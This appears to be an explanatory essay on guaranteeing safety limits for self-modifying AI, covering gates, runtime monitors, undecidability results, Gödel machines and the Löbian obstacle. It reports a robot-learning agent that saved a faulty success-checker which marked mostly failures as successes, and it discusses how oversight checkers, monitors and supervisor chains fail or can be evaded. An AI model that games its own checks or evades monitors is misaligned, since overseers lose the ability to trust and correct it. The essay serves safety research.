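# Bounding the behaviour of self-modifying AI systems before deployment

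## What it means to bound a system that changes itself

A self-modifying system can change the code or parameters that determine its later behaviour. Some aircraft controllers retune themselves in flight. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, can edit the program they run in, and AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. As early as 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that could design better machines. Engineers usually establish safety by examining one finished version before release, but a self-modifying system changes afterwards. Bounding such a system means guaranteeing, before release, that its behaviour will stay within stated limits through all its later changes.

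A thermostat shows what such a guarantee involves. Bresolin (2013), in *HyLTL*, models one with two equations for the room temperature x. With the heater off, dx/dt = −0.2x, so the room cools towards zero. With the heater on, dx/dt = 30 − 0.2x, so the room would warm towards 150 degrees if the heater stayed on. The heater comes on between 17 and 19 degrees and goes off between 21 and 23. Bresolin writes the requirement that the room stay between 15 and 25 degrees as the formula G(x ≥ 15 ∧ x ≤ 25), where G means "always". A precise statement like this of what a system must always or never do is called a specification. If the controller rewrote its own rules, say to save fuel, the specification would stay the same.

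### Three kinds of self-modification

In the mildest case, a fixed rule adjusts the system's parameters. The heating controller, for example, moves its two switching temperatures a little after each fuel bill but never changes the rule for moving them.

A language model could instead rewrite the controller's program. The model stays the same, but its harness changes. The harness is the prompts, tools and program code that surround the model and turn its output into actions. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the current harness runs a batch of tasks and an update procedure uses the records to produce a revision. Later runs load the revision if it passes assessment; otherwise they keep the old harness. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the parameters of deployed language models do not change automatically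 with use, so the software around them is easier to revise.

A model can also help produce its own successor by writing training data or code for it, or by judging the candidates. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates. For example, a heating controller might write the tests for its replacement.

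These cases overlap. As *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, parts of the update rule can be components that the system changes, and a tuning rule that can edit itself is no longer fixed. A stored note can also work much as code does, as when the controller saves the remark "the thermometer by the window reads three degrees low" and later acts on it. Chen and colleagues accordingly count memory entries among the things that evolve. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) orders the targets of change by depth, from tools and memory, through the organisation of the program, to the model's parameters. Depth is a poor guide to danger, though, because one wrong number is enough to make the thermostat dangerous.

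### Why a certificate can lapse

A certificate is evidence, such as a proof or a statistical test result, that a stated version or change meets a specification. For the original thermostat, a proof takes a few lines. The room starts at 20 degrees. While the heater is off, the room cools until the heater comes on, at 17 degrees at the latest. While the heater is on, the room warms until the heater goes off, at 23 degrees at the latest. Switching the heater does not itself change the temperature, so the room stays between 17 and 23 degrees, and therefore between 15 and 25. The range from 17 to 23 is an invariant, a property that holds at the start and is preserved by every permitted step, and so always holds.

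The proof depends on the numbers 17 and 23, so it fails once the controller changes 23 to 27, and anyone who rereads it can see why. Other changes can break a guarantee by affecting something outside the modified code. *DesCert* (2022), a report on certifying safety-critical software, sets out a system guarantee as an implication: if the assumptions about the outside world, the physical plant, the sensors, the actuators and the operator all hold, and the software produces the right outputs, then the system meets its requirement. Rewriting the software can make any of those assumptions false. Suppose the heating controller starts to record temperatures in Fahrenheit. A separate, unchanged safety cut-off still compares the recorded number with 25, so a reading of 68 makes it hold the heater off while the room falls below 15. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes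 the same kind of fault in robots. When learning updates the statistics that scale a robot's actions, a safety limit in the old coordinates needs rechecking, although the limit itself has not changed.

The question is therefore about each modification rather than any single version. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) asks whether every new capability preserves the safety of the last. Inspecting only the final version does not help much, because *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) observes that a correct final program does not establish that the intermediate generations ran safely. For example, a controller that overheats a bedroom for one night and then repairs itself has still violated a specification that the temperature must always stay within a safe range.

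### Four places to put a bound

An engineer can try to prove the specification for every version that the controller could become. This is feasible when the versions differ only in numbers. *Parametric Systems* (2019) does this for a temperature controller, deriving constraints on its parameters that make the safe range an invariant. Suppose that, in Bresolin's equations, the controller can choose any temperature a for switching on and any higher temperature b for switching off, and that the relay can respond up to 0.05 time units late. A heated room keeps warming during the delay, from b to as much as 150 − (150 − b)e^(−0.01). This stays at or below 25 only if b is at most about 23.7. The same calculation for a cooling room requires a to be at least about 15.2. Any tuning rule that keeps a and b within those limits keeps the room in the safe range, so nobody needs to check the individual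 changes.

This bound holds only if the equations and the delay are right and every version the system can reach belongs to the family in the proof. A controller that learns to use a weather forecast to heat the room ahead of a cold front has left the family. It may be safe, but the proof doesn't cover it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) proved a similar theorem about learning in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. The standard guarantee for a learner is that enough independent data from an unchanging source will bring it close to the best predictor in its family. A learner that modifies itself keeps this guarantee exactly when the union of all the families it can reach under its own change rule has bounded capacity, which roughly means a limit on how complicated a pattern it can fit. In their example, the learner fits polynomials and may raise the degree by one whenever that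 improves its score. Without a cap on the degree, the guarantee can disappear even though each step improves the score.

Where the possible versions vary too much for one proof to cover them all, the bound can be enforced at each change. A gate accepts or rejects a proposed change before it takes effect. Its checker either compares the new version, called the candidate, with the incumbent, the version now in use, or tests the candidate directly. A sound checker never accepts something that violates the specification, though it may reject things that meet it. A complete checker accepts everything that meets the specification. For the heating controller, a checker that accepts only two-threshold programs with a and b inside the limits above is sound but incomplete, because it rejects the forecasting controller even if that controller meets the specification. Running each candidate through an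 accurate simulation of one winter week is complete but not sound, because every good controller passes but one that fails in July may pass too. For programs in general, no checker can be sound, complete and always reach an answer, so designers of gates normally give up some completeness. They cannot give it up entirely, because, as Scrivens (2026) points out in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a gate that rejects every change is trivially safe but accomplishes nothing.

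If the checker is sound, the guarantee carries forward by induction: the first version meets the specification, each accepted change preserves that property, and so every version meets it. This also requires that no change take effect except through the gate, and that the checker and the specification belong to the protected part, which is the code, data or hardware that the system cannot change and on which the guarantee rests. An experiment in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* shows what can go wrong when a system supplies its own judge. In one simulated run of a robot-learning system called SEAR, the agent saved a faulty program for recognising success. Of the 699 later attempts that the program marked as successes, 91% were failures. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two sibling runs without that program. Three runs are weak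 evidence for the size of the effect, but the mechanism is fairly clear.

The gate must also test candidates against the specification itself. If it only required that each candidate let the room get at most a tenth of a degree hotter than the incumbent does, 21 accepted changes could raise the ceiling from 23 degrees to 25.1. Wei and colleagues derive the general result that if every update may make performance on an earlier task slightly worse, the permitted losses add up. Error probabilities add up too. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) uses the standard inequality that the chance of at least one violation in a series of rounds is no greater than the sum of the bounds for the individual rounds. A 1% bound per round therefore gives a bound of 10% for ten rounds and 100% for a hundred, at which point it guarantees nothing. A gate that relies on statistics thus needs a risk budget, which is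 the total probability of error allowed across all accepted changes. Its trials must also be harmless, because a candidate can freeze the pipes during the test that leads to its rejection, and restoring the old software will not repair them.

Another approach is to leave the changes alone and watch what the system does. A runtime monitor watches the running system and intervenes when it nears a forbidden state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a main controller of any kind proposes an action and the monitor lets it through if it is safe. Otherwise, a simple backup controller replaces or modifies the action. The paper's central distinction is between states that satisfy the specification now and states from which the system can keep satisfying it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has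 not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Similarly, with the heater on and the room at 24.9 degrees, the specification holds, but the relay's delay of 0.05 time units means the room will pass 26. The monitor has to take over at 23.7 degrees when the temperature is rising and at 15.2 when it is falling. These are the same numbers as in the proof over all thresholds, but here they constrain the heater, and the program can be anything.

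A monitor suits a self-modifying system because, as Hobbs and colleagues stress, engineers need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) therefore allows upgrades of the unverified function after certification. The guarantee still depends on other parts of the system working. In the heating example, the thermometer must read correctly, the monitor must act in time, the controller must be unable to alter or bypass the monitor, and the backup must work from every state in which it may have to take over. The last condition is easy to meet at the upper temperature limit, where the backup switches the heater off. At the lower limit, the backup switches the heater on, but this will not keep the room at 15 degrees if the boiler is broken or a window is open in January. Hobbs and colleagues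 state that guarantees from a model become invalid when the real system departs from it significantly.

Last, the equipment can set the bound. *Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a room model in which a heater running continuously brings the room to the outside temperature plus a constant, the heater's capacity. If the outside temperature never exceeds 10 degrees and the capacity is 15, no program can heat the room above 25 degrees, and one can know this without reading the program. The bound holds only if the software cannot change the hardware or get heat from elsewhere (such as a fan heater on a smart socket), the weather stays within the assumed range, and no strong sun falls on the windows. Wei and colleagues recommend the same kind of protection for robots, with emergency stops and limits on force and speed that the system cannot edit.

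A cap on the heater's capacity is a crude limit because it does not change with the weather. To hold the room at 15 degrees when it is −5 outside, the heater must be able to warm it by at least 20 degrees. If the same heater is left on when it is 10 degrees outside, it brings the room to 30. The cap also does nothing to keep the room above the lower limit. That would take a second, background heater that the software cannot switch off, and the two heaters could keep the room in range only where the outside temperature varies by less than ten degrees. In most climates, the equipment can make the worst case milder, but ensuring that the room stays within the specification requires a monitor, a gate or a proof.

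### Bounding without predicting

None of these bounds requires anyone to foresee what the controller will do. This is true of Bresolin's thermostat even before it rewrites anything. The model lets the heater come on at any moment while the room cools from 19 to 17 degrees, so infinitely many temperature curves are possible. Nobody can deduce from the model what the temperature will be at three in the afternoon, yet every curve that starts at 20 stays between 17 and 23. Because a bound only rules out some courses of events and doesn't pick one, it can still hold after a change of program that would make any prediction worthless. Prediction can also fail when the rules are fully known, because small errors can grow in some feedback loops until a forecast is useless.

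Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which the unpredictable component was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected an imminent collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not need to predict what an unconscious pilot would do with the controls.

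However, a bound covers only what its specification mentions, and the behaviour it leaves free can undermine its assumptions. A requirement to keep a room between 15 and 25 degrees doesn't stop a rewritten controller from switching the heater on and off every few seconds. If this wears out the relay until its response time rises from 0.05 to 0.1 time units, the monitor still steps in at 23.7 degrees, as designed, but the room reaches 26.2.

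## Proofs that no general checker can exist, and what can be checked anyway

The halting problem is why no general program checker can be sound, complete and certain to reach an answer. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever on that input.

Turing's result has a short proof. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of a program p, uses H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text, and then does the opposite. When D is run on its own text, it runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

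### From halting to safety

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to safety with a small construction that also works for a thermostat. For any program T and input I, one can write a controller that holds the room between 17 and 23 degrees by the usual rule while running T on I one step at a time in a closed-off part of its memory. If T ever stops, the controller locks the heater on and the room heats up past 25 degrees, so the controller violates its specification exactly when T stops on I. If a checker could determine, for every controller, whether it will ever violate the specification, running the checker on this controller would show whether T stops on I. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker exists.

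A checker that runs the controller in an exact simulation will eventually find a violation if there is one, but if there is none, the simulation keeps running and never shows that the controller is safe.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns only the outputs programs give for their inputs and some programs have it while others lack it. The proof is nearly the same. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. (If the silent program has the property, let q be one that lacks it.) A program that first runs T on I and then behaves like q will match q if T stops and the silent program otherwise. Deciding whether this program has the property would therefore decide whether T stops.

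The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. A checker can easily tell, for example, whether the second line of a thermostat program sets a switching-off temperature below 23.7. Alfonseca and colleagues omit this qualification when they state the theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The qualification matters because a checker can often establish a fact about a program's behaviour by reading its text.

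Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They define containment as a control that stops a program when running it would harm people and lets it run in every other case. They assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. The control would then have to tell harmful runs from harmless ones without error, which is impossible. A weaker control can still prevent harm. A monitor that switches the heater off at 23.7 degrees, whatever the controller does, makes the trick controller harmless without determining whether T stops. This monitor falls short of containment because it will sometimes overrule a controller that was about to switch the heater off anyway. Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that a checker must simulate the program it judges. The proof for the original thermostat is a counterexample,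 because it uses two thresholds and no simulation.

### Whether safety survives the next change

These results concern one fixed program. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends them to a program that changes. In this model every program has a number x, and a computable rule Φ turns version x into the next version, Φ(x). P is the set of behaviours that count as safe. A change preserves the status of x if x and Φ(x) are both in P or both outside it. The persistence theorem is that no algorithm can decide for every x whether the change preserves its status. It holds under these conditions:

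- What the next version does depends only on what the present version does, and not on how its code is written.
- At least one safe version has an unsafe successor.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.

The proof applies Rice's theorem "one level up", in Gumbau Mezquita's phrase. Since the next behaviour depends only on the present behaviour, "the change preserves this program's status" is a property of what the program computes. The silent program has this property and the safe version with an unsafe successor lacks it, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide the property for every program.

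Gumbau Mezquita then draws a corollary that does not follow from the theorem, though it would matter much more to anyone designing a gate. The corollary is that even when the present version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be, so a lasting certificate is possible only once the system's behaviour has stopped changing. The paper's own example is a counterexample. In it, P contains the programs that give an output for every input, and Φ turns each program into one that gives no output for any input except possibly 0. No successor is ever in P, so if the present version is known to be in P, an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right about the next one. Persistence is still undecidable in this example, but only because it is undecidable whether the *present* version is in P.

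For some update rules, knowing that the current version of a system is safe does not help determine whether the next version will be. One example is a family of heating controllers that keep a room between 17 and 23 degrees and store a text file they never use. An update makes each controller run its file as a program and lock the heater on if that program ever stops. Every current version is safe, and its designers can prove it, but deciding whether each successor is safe would require solving the halting problem.

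For other update rules the question is easy to answer. A rule that only moves the thermostat's two thresholds within limits proven safe can keep changing the thermostat's behaviour forever without making it unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita partly concedes this when discussing containment: if designers restrict Φ to a small, fixed set of permitted transformations, the theorem may not apply, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. The theorem also does not apply to a system whose gate uses a sound checker, because no safe version then has an unsafe successor.

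Self-modification probably adds nothing to Rice's theorem. Any self-modifying program is equivalent to a fixed interpreter that carries out instructions stored as data, which the system can overwrite. The whole history of versions is then a single run of one fixed program, and "every version keeps the room in range" is a statement about that run, which the older theorems already cover. *Pure Infinitely Self-Modifying Code is Realizable and Turing-complete* (Morse, 2018) describes a model in which every instruction only modifies other instructions, and it can still compute anything a Turing machine can.

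Self-modification does change how much work a proof takes. For Bresolin's thermostat, the invariant involves only the temperature. For a controller that rewrites itself, the invariant must also describe every program text that the memory could come to hold. That description takes one line if the update rule allows only new values for two numbers, but if the rule allows any text, the proof must again cover arbitrary programs.

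### Supervisors without end

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI system check the first, a third check the second, and so on never produces a certificate. A supervisor that can audit a general AI must itself be able to run any program. If it also modifies itself, the persistence theorem applies to it, and the same is true of the supervisor above it. However many supervisors are added, the last one remains uncertified. Gumbau Mezquita directs this argument at scalable oversight, the research programme of using weaker or comparable AI systems to oversee stronger ones.

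The argument depends on the supervisors modifying themselves, but it includes no proof that they must. A fixed checker has no next version, so a tower with one at the top avoids this regress.

Gumbau Mezquita rules out simple supervisors on the grounds that a changing system can always evade them. The proof covers checkers that see only a system's outputs on finitely many inputs. Suppose the tests at stage t use inputs 0 to t, and version t is correct on those inputs and wrong on all others. Every version then passes all its tests but fails on input t + 1. This is a sound warning about growing test suites, but the proof does not apply to a checker that reads code. For example, if the code turns a heater off at 23 degrees and nothing else in the program controls the heater, such a checker can draw a conclusion about every winter without testing each one.

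Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, describes an older regress that concerns mistakes. A proof deserves only as much trust as the verifier that checked it. The verifier may contain an error, so it needs a verifier too, and the chain typically ends with a human whose reasoning nobody can verify. Having a program verify itself does not solve the problem, because a bug could make it approve itself wrongly. Yampolskiy concludes that complete certainty is impossible even in theory and that more checking only raises the probability of being right.

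That argument does apply to fixed checkers, but it applies equally to every theorem in mathematics, and it gives engineers a reason to keep the checker small rather than to give up on checking. If the checker is in the protected part, people can examine it carefully once and rely on that work for every later change. Some risk remains, since a system that proposes thousands of changes has thousands of chances to hit a bug in the checker. If the system may also replace the checker, Löb's theorem poses a further obstacle because it limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

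### What a checker can still accept

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but disputes its relevance. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers study particular programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

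Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change cannot be restricted in this way. CSER answers that engineers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either.

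The disagreement looks different for a self-modifying system, because engineers can make the first version easy to reason about, but the system writes the second. CSER's reply therefore holds only if a gate keeps the system from adopting programs that the checker cannot handle. No theorem forbids such a gate, because it rejects every program it cannot show to be safe, including some that are safe.

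The theorems imply that any sound checker for arbitrary programs that always reaches an answer must reject infinitely many safe ones. If it rejected only finitely many, a programmer could add those as a list of exceptions and get a perfect checker, which cannot exist. There is also no best checker, because anyone who proves a rejected program safe can add it to the list. Rice's theorem does not determine how many *useful* programs a checker rejects, which is a practical question. Gumbau Mezquita discusses having the AI attach a formal proof to each action it proposes. This keeps the checker fast, because checking a proof is easier than finding one, but the AI then cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

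Restricting the language a program is written in can make the program easier to check. For two-threshold thermostats with a known relay delay, a checker can be both sound and complete, because it only has to compare two numbers with two limits. A less restrictive language still helps if it requires the number of times each loop runs to be fixed before the loop starts. Every program then stops, so a checker can find out what a program does on a given input by running it. A claim about all inputs may still need a proof.

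Real computers are also finite, and such questions are decidable in principle for a machine with a fixed memory. An algorithm can start from the initial state, list every state the machine can reach under every possible input, and look for a forbidden one. This covers self-modification too, because the program is part of the memory and the listed states therefore include every later version. Melo and colleagues argued in 2025, according to Gumbau Mezquita, that restricting AI to finite machines that always halt would make alignment decidable. Gumbau Mezquita replies with Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a statement holds in finite structures of every size. This objection matters for a system that can keep acquiring hardware, but if a system cannot leave one computer, a guarantee about that computer is enough.

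But the search is usually far too large to complete. Chess, Gumbau Mezquita's example of a finite problem that no machine can search completely, has about 10^44 positions. A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. These are worst cases, and a proof can often avoid the search, as with the thermostat invariant, which covers infinitely many temperatures in a few lines.

Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that no algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops, having written the most symbols possible for a machine with its number of states. Busy beavers of any one size can be recognised, but the methods must become more complex without limit as the size grows. Their 2021 paper listed the five-state case as open. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled it in 2024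 with a machine-checked proof.

### Proofs about code that rewrites itself

Programmers have written code that changes its own machine instructions for decades, and a few researchers have proved such programs correct. Myreen, in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, credits the first method to Gerth, who in 1991 treated all code as data. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg handled more realistic machine languages in *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007). As Myreen describes it, their logic lets different blocks of code occupy overlapping parts of memory at different times, but when the processor begins to execute at an address, one of the blocks specified for that address must be in place. They used Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, to verify many small examples, some of which generate new code as they run. Their theorems establish that a program behaves correctly for as long as it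 runs, but not that it finishes.

Myreen's 2010 proof covers a whole just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program is running. Fast implementations of Java and C# depend on this technique. Myreen's input language has only eight instructions, including "push", "subtract" and "jump if equal", and each has a fixed translation.

The more ambitious of Myreen's two versions translates code only when the program needs it. Each jump starts out as a call that gives the code generator the number of the next instruction. When the program reaches the call, the generator checks a table for a translation of that instruction and, if there is none, translates a stretch of code. It then overwrites the five-byte call with a five-byte jump directly to the translation. The compiler makes no other changes to existing code, and it never changes a branch that the program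 doesn't take.

Myreen proved that every step preserves an invariant. The stack in memory matches the original program's stack, and every address in the table holds a correct translation. Each jump is either a call to the generator with the right number or a direct jump to the address in the table. The generator, which is the protected part here, stays unchanged in memory. So if the original program stops and there is enough memory, the machine code also stops, with the same result. The theorem covers only programs that stop, so Myreen did not have to determine which ones do.

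Myreen wrote about 4,500 lines of proof scripts and related code for this work and reused about 8,200 more. The compiled code found the greatest common divisor of 2 and 200,000,000 in 0.13 seconds, about as fast as an ordinary C program.

The guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the processor, and for self-modifying programs it matters how that model treats the instruction cache. Processors keep copies of recent instructions in this cache, so a program that overwrites an instruction may go on running the old copy. Cai and colleagues ignored the cache. Myreen included it but found Intel's manual ambiguous about what clears it, so he assumed only that one type of jump does. If that jump left old instructions in a processor's cache, the program could go wrong even though every step of the proof was valid.

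Myreen's compiler counts as static under Gumbau Mezquita's definition, because the function it computes stays the same even though its code changes. A hot patcher, which repairs running software, would be a harder case, because the repair is meant to change what the software does. Buzzetti's *Smocq*, a student project presented in June 2026, extends an existing proof platform to code that modifies even parts of single instructions. It contains a detailed proof for a toy program and a proof sketch for a realistic hot patcher.

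## The Gödel machine and a proof checker that replaced itself

Myreen proved the just-in-time compiler correct before it ran. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives a detailed design for a more ambitious machine, which searches for such proofs while it is running and rewrites itself when it finds one. A Gödel machine may change any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that the change is useful. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself.

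### What the machine must prove

The machine runs on ordinary hardware in discrete steps, up to a last step T. Its initial program has two parts. A problem solver, which can be any existing method, interacts with the outside world. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for useful rewrites.

The goal is to maximise a utility function u, which is normally the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life:

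u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here s is the state of the machine at the current step t, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the expected value given s and Env. For a heating controller, the reward might be one point for every minute the room is between 15 and 25 degrees, minus the cost of fuel.

The designers write a set of axioms into the initial program, and every proof starts from these. They describe:

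- how each hardware instruction changes the state of the machine
- which inputs count as rewards, and what instructions and actions cost
- how the environment can react, which may be as vague as "according to some computable probability distribution"
- arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of text
- the initial program, including the proof searcher
- the utility function.

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own text.

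Short programs called proof techniques build the proofs one line at a time. Each line is an axiom, an inference from earlier lines, or a record of what some part of the memory contained at a certain step. No instruction can add an incorrect line, so checking a finished proof is trivial. A proof technique also writes a candidate program called switchprog, which would carry out the rewrite. Before switchprog may run, the proof must end with a statement of this form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

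u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1 at step t₁, switchprog takes over, and if it is 0, the present program keeps running and searching for other rewrites. The theorem refers to a future step because checking and switching take time. Once switchprog takes over, it may overwrite everything except a few items reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. It may also replace the utility function, if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

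Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that running a switchprog that passed the test has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. It assumes that the utility function can be written formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. The proof relies on the fact that the search continues while the switchbit is 0, so the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of every rewrite the present program would find later. If one of those were worth waiting for, the inequality would be false. Both sides count rewards up to step T, so a proof that a rewrite is useful also accounts for the changes the rewritten program will later make to itself.

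Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", but the optimum is relative to the axioms and the searcher, so a better rewrite that the searcher would never find does not count. Consistency is also too weak an assumption, because consistent axioms can be false. The theorem needs axioms from which no false target theorem can be proved. Suppose the environment axioms include the consistent but false claim that the outside temperature never falls below zero. A heating controller might correctly deduce from this that deleting its frost protection would save fuel, and the pipes would then freeze on the first cold night.

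Even with true axioms, the machine does not have to meet a specification. Its test compares expected total utility, so a rewrite that overheats a bedroom for one night passes if it saves enough fuel over the winter. To guard against this, designers can use a utility function that measures the worst case, which Schmidhuber allows, or give forbidden states an enormous penalty. The first rewrite may also remove the test. Schmidhuber mentions that in environments where repeating one simple action earns the most reward, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time.

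### Why useful proofs are hard to find

In 2006 Schmidhuber wrote, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, that practical implementations of the Gödel machine did not yet exist and would probably require a careful choice of axioms and proof searcher. In 2011 Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber reported that they had built a virtual machine for running one. Later systems that borrow the name, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and Statistical Gödel Machines, test their changes instead of proving them useful.

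One reason is that the search takes so long. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among all possible proof techniques according to their probability, and each extra instruction makes a technique less probable. If there are ten possible instructions, a technique of 30 instructions gets about one part in 10³⁰ of the time. This factor of 10³⁰ does not grow with the difficulty of the theorem, so Schmidhuber can prove that the search has the best possible order of complexity. The machine could later replace the searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher has to find that first improvement.

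A target theorem is also demanding because it compares two complete futures. Schmidhuber points out that the machine needs to prove only which future is better, without calculating the value of either. For example, suppose the initial problem solver begins with a long set-up phase, and the environment gives the maximum reward for pressing a lever repeatedly. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should skip the set-up and start pressing, but few real tasks are this simple.

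Some improvements are out of reach however long the search runs. For any gate that always reaches an answer, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct a candidate that defeats it. The incumbent outputs 0 on a certain input, where 1 would be better. The candidate runs the gate on its own text, and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The candidate is therefore an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it, so a sound gate must reject it and lose an improvement. The same construction defeats a procedure that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, because the program that generates the list can contain the construction.

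Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting the gate to a finite list of candidates and a fixed running time for each. The guarantee then covers only the score a candidate reaches within that time, and they construct a chain of updates in which every step raises this score but lowers the true one. A Gödel machine with true axioms avoids this problem because its target theorem covers the rest of its lifetime, which also makes the theorem so hard to prove.

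Another rewrite that Schmidhuber considers easy to prove useful is one that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. However, a faster searcher leads to earlier rewrites, which helps only if the rewrites that pass the test really are useful. To count that benefit, the machine would have to prove statements of the form "if the axioms prove that a rewrite is useful, then it is useful". Löb's theorem severely limits which of these it can prove.

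### Löb's theorem

Let T be a set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic. Logicians can code proofs as numbers to express "T proves φ" as a statement in the language of T, written □φ. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The statement □φ → φ expresses that T is reliable about φ, meaning that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it already proves. When φ is 0 = 1, □φ → φ amounts to "T is consistent", so T can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

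The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three facts about □. If T proves a statement, it also proves that it does so. T proves that □ respects inference, meaning that □(φ → χ) and □φ together give □χ. T also proves □φ → □□φ for every φ. Gödel's method of self-reference then supplies a sentence ψ for which T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. The argument runs as follows:

1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), so by the first two facts it proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
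2. T also proves □ψ → □□ψ, and therefore □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ.
4. The statement □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ and therefore also □ψ.
5. From □ψ → φ and □ψ, T proves φ.

### Why a proof-based agent cannot approve its own copy

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied this to agents that build other agents. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, which can do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward design fails to tile, a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle.

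A hypothetical controller takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning here that the room will stay at or below 25 degrees. Its designers offer it a successor with the same rule and T but a faster processor. Installing the successor is also an action, so the controller needs a proof in T that whatever the successor does will be safe.

By examining the successor's code, the controller can prove that the successor takes an action b only if T proves that b is safe. To conclude that b is safe, the controller must also prove that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves that implication only if T already proves that b is safe. The controller would therefore have to prove separately, in advance, that each action its successor might take is safe.

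This might be feasible for a thermostat, which has few actions, but the point of building a more capable successor is usually that it will find actions its predecessor could not have found. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, made this requirement central to their paper on "Vingean reflection", reliable reasoning about one's own smarter successors. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives their Vingean principle that an agent can reason about smarter successors only in general terms, because foreseeing each of their actions would take as much intelligence as they have. Such reasoning amounts to bounding a successor's behaviour without predicting it, and the obstacle blocks its simplest form, "whatever my successor does, it will have proved it safe first".

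The argument does not depend on the faster processor, so the controller cannot approve an exact copy of itself either. It also cannot prove that its own actions tomorrow will be safe. An agent that may choose only what it can prove safe therefore has a reason to switch itself off, and *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes self-destruction as a problem for most logical agents with a strong safety requirement. Limiting the agent's lifetime or the length of its proofs does not fully remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

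### Ways round the obstacle

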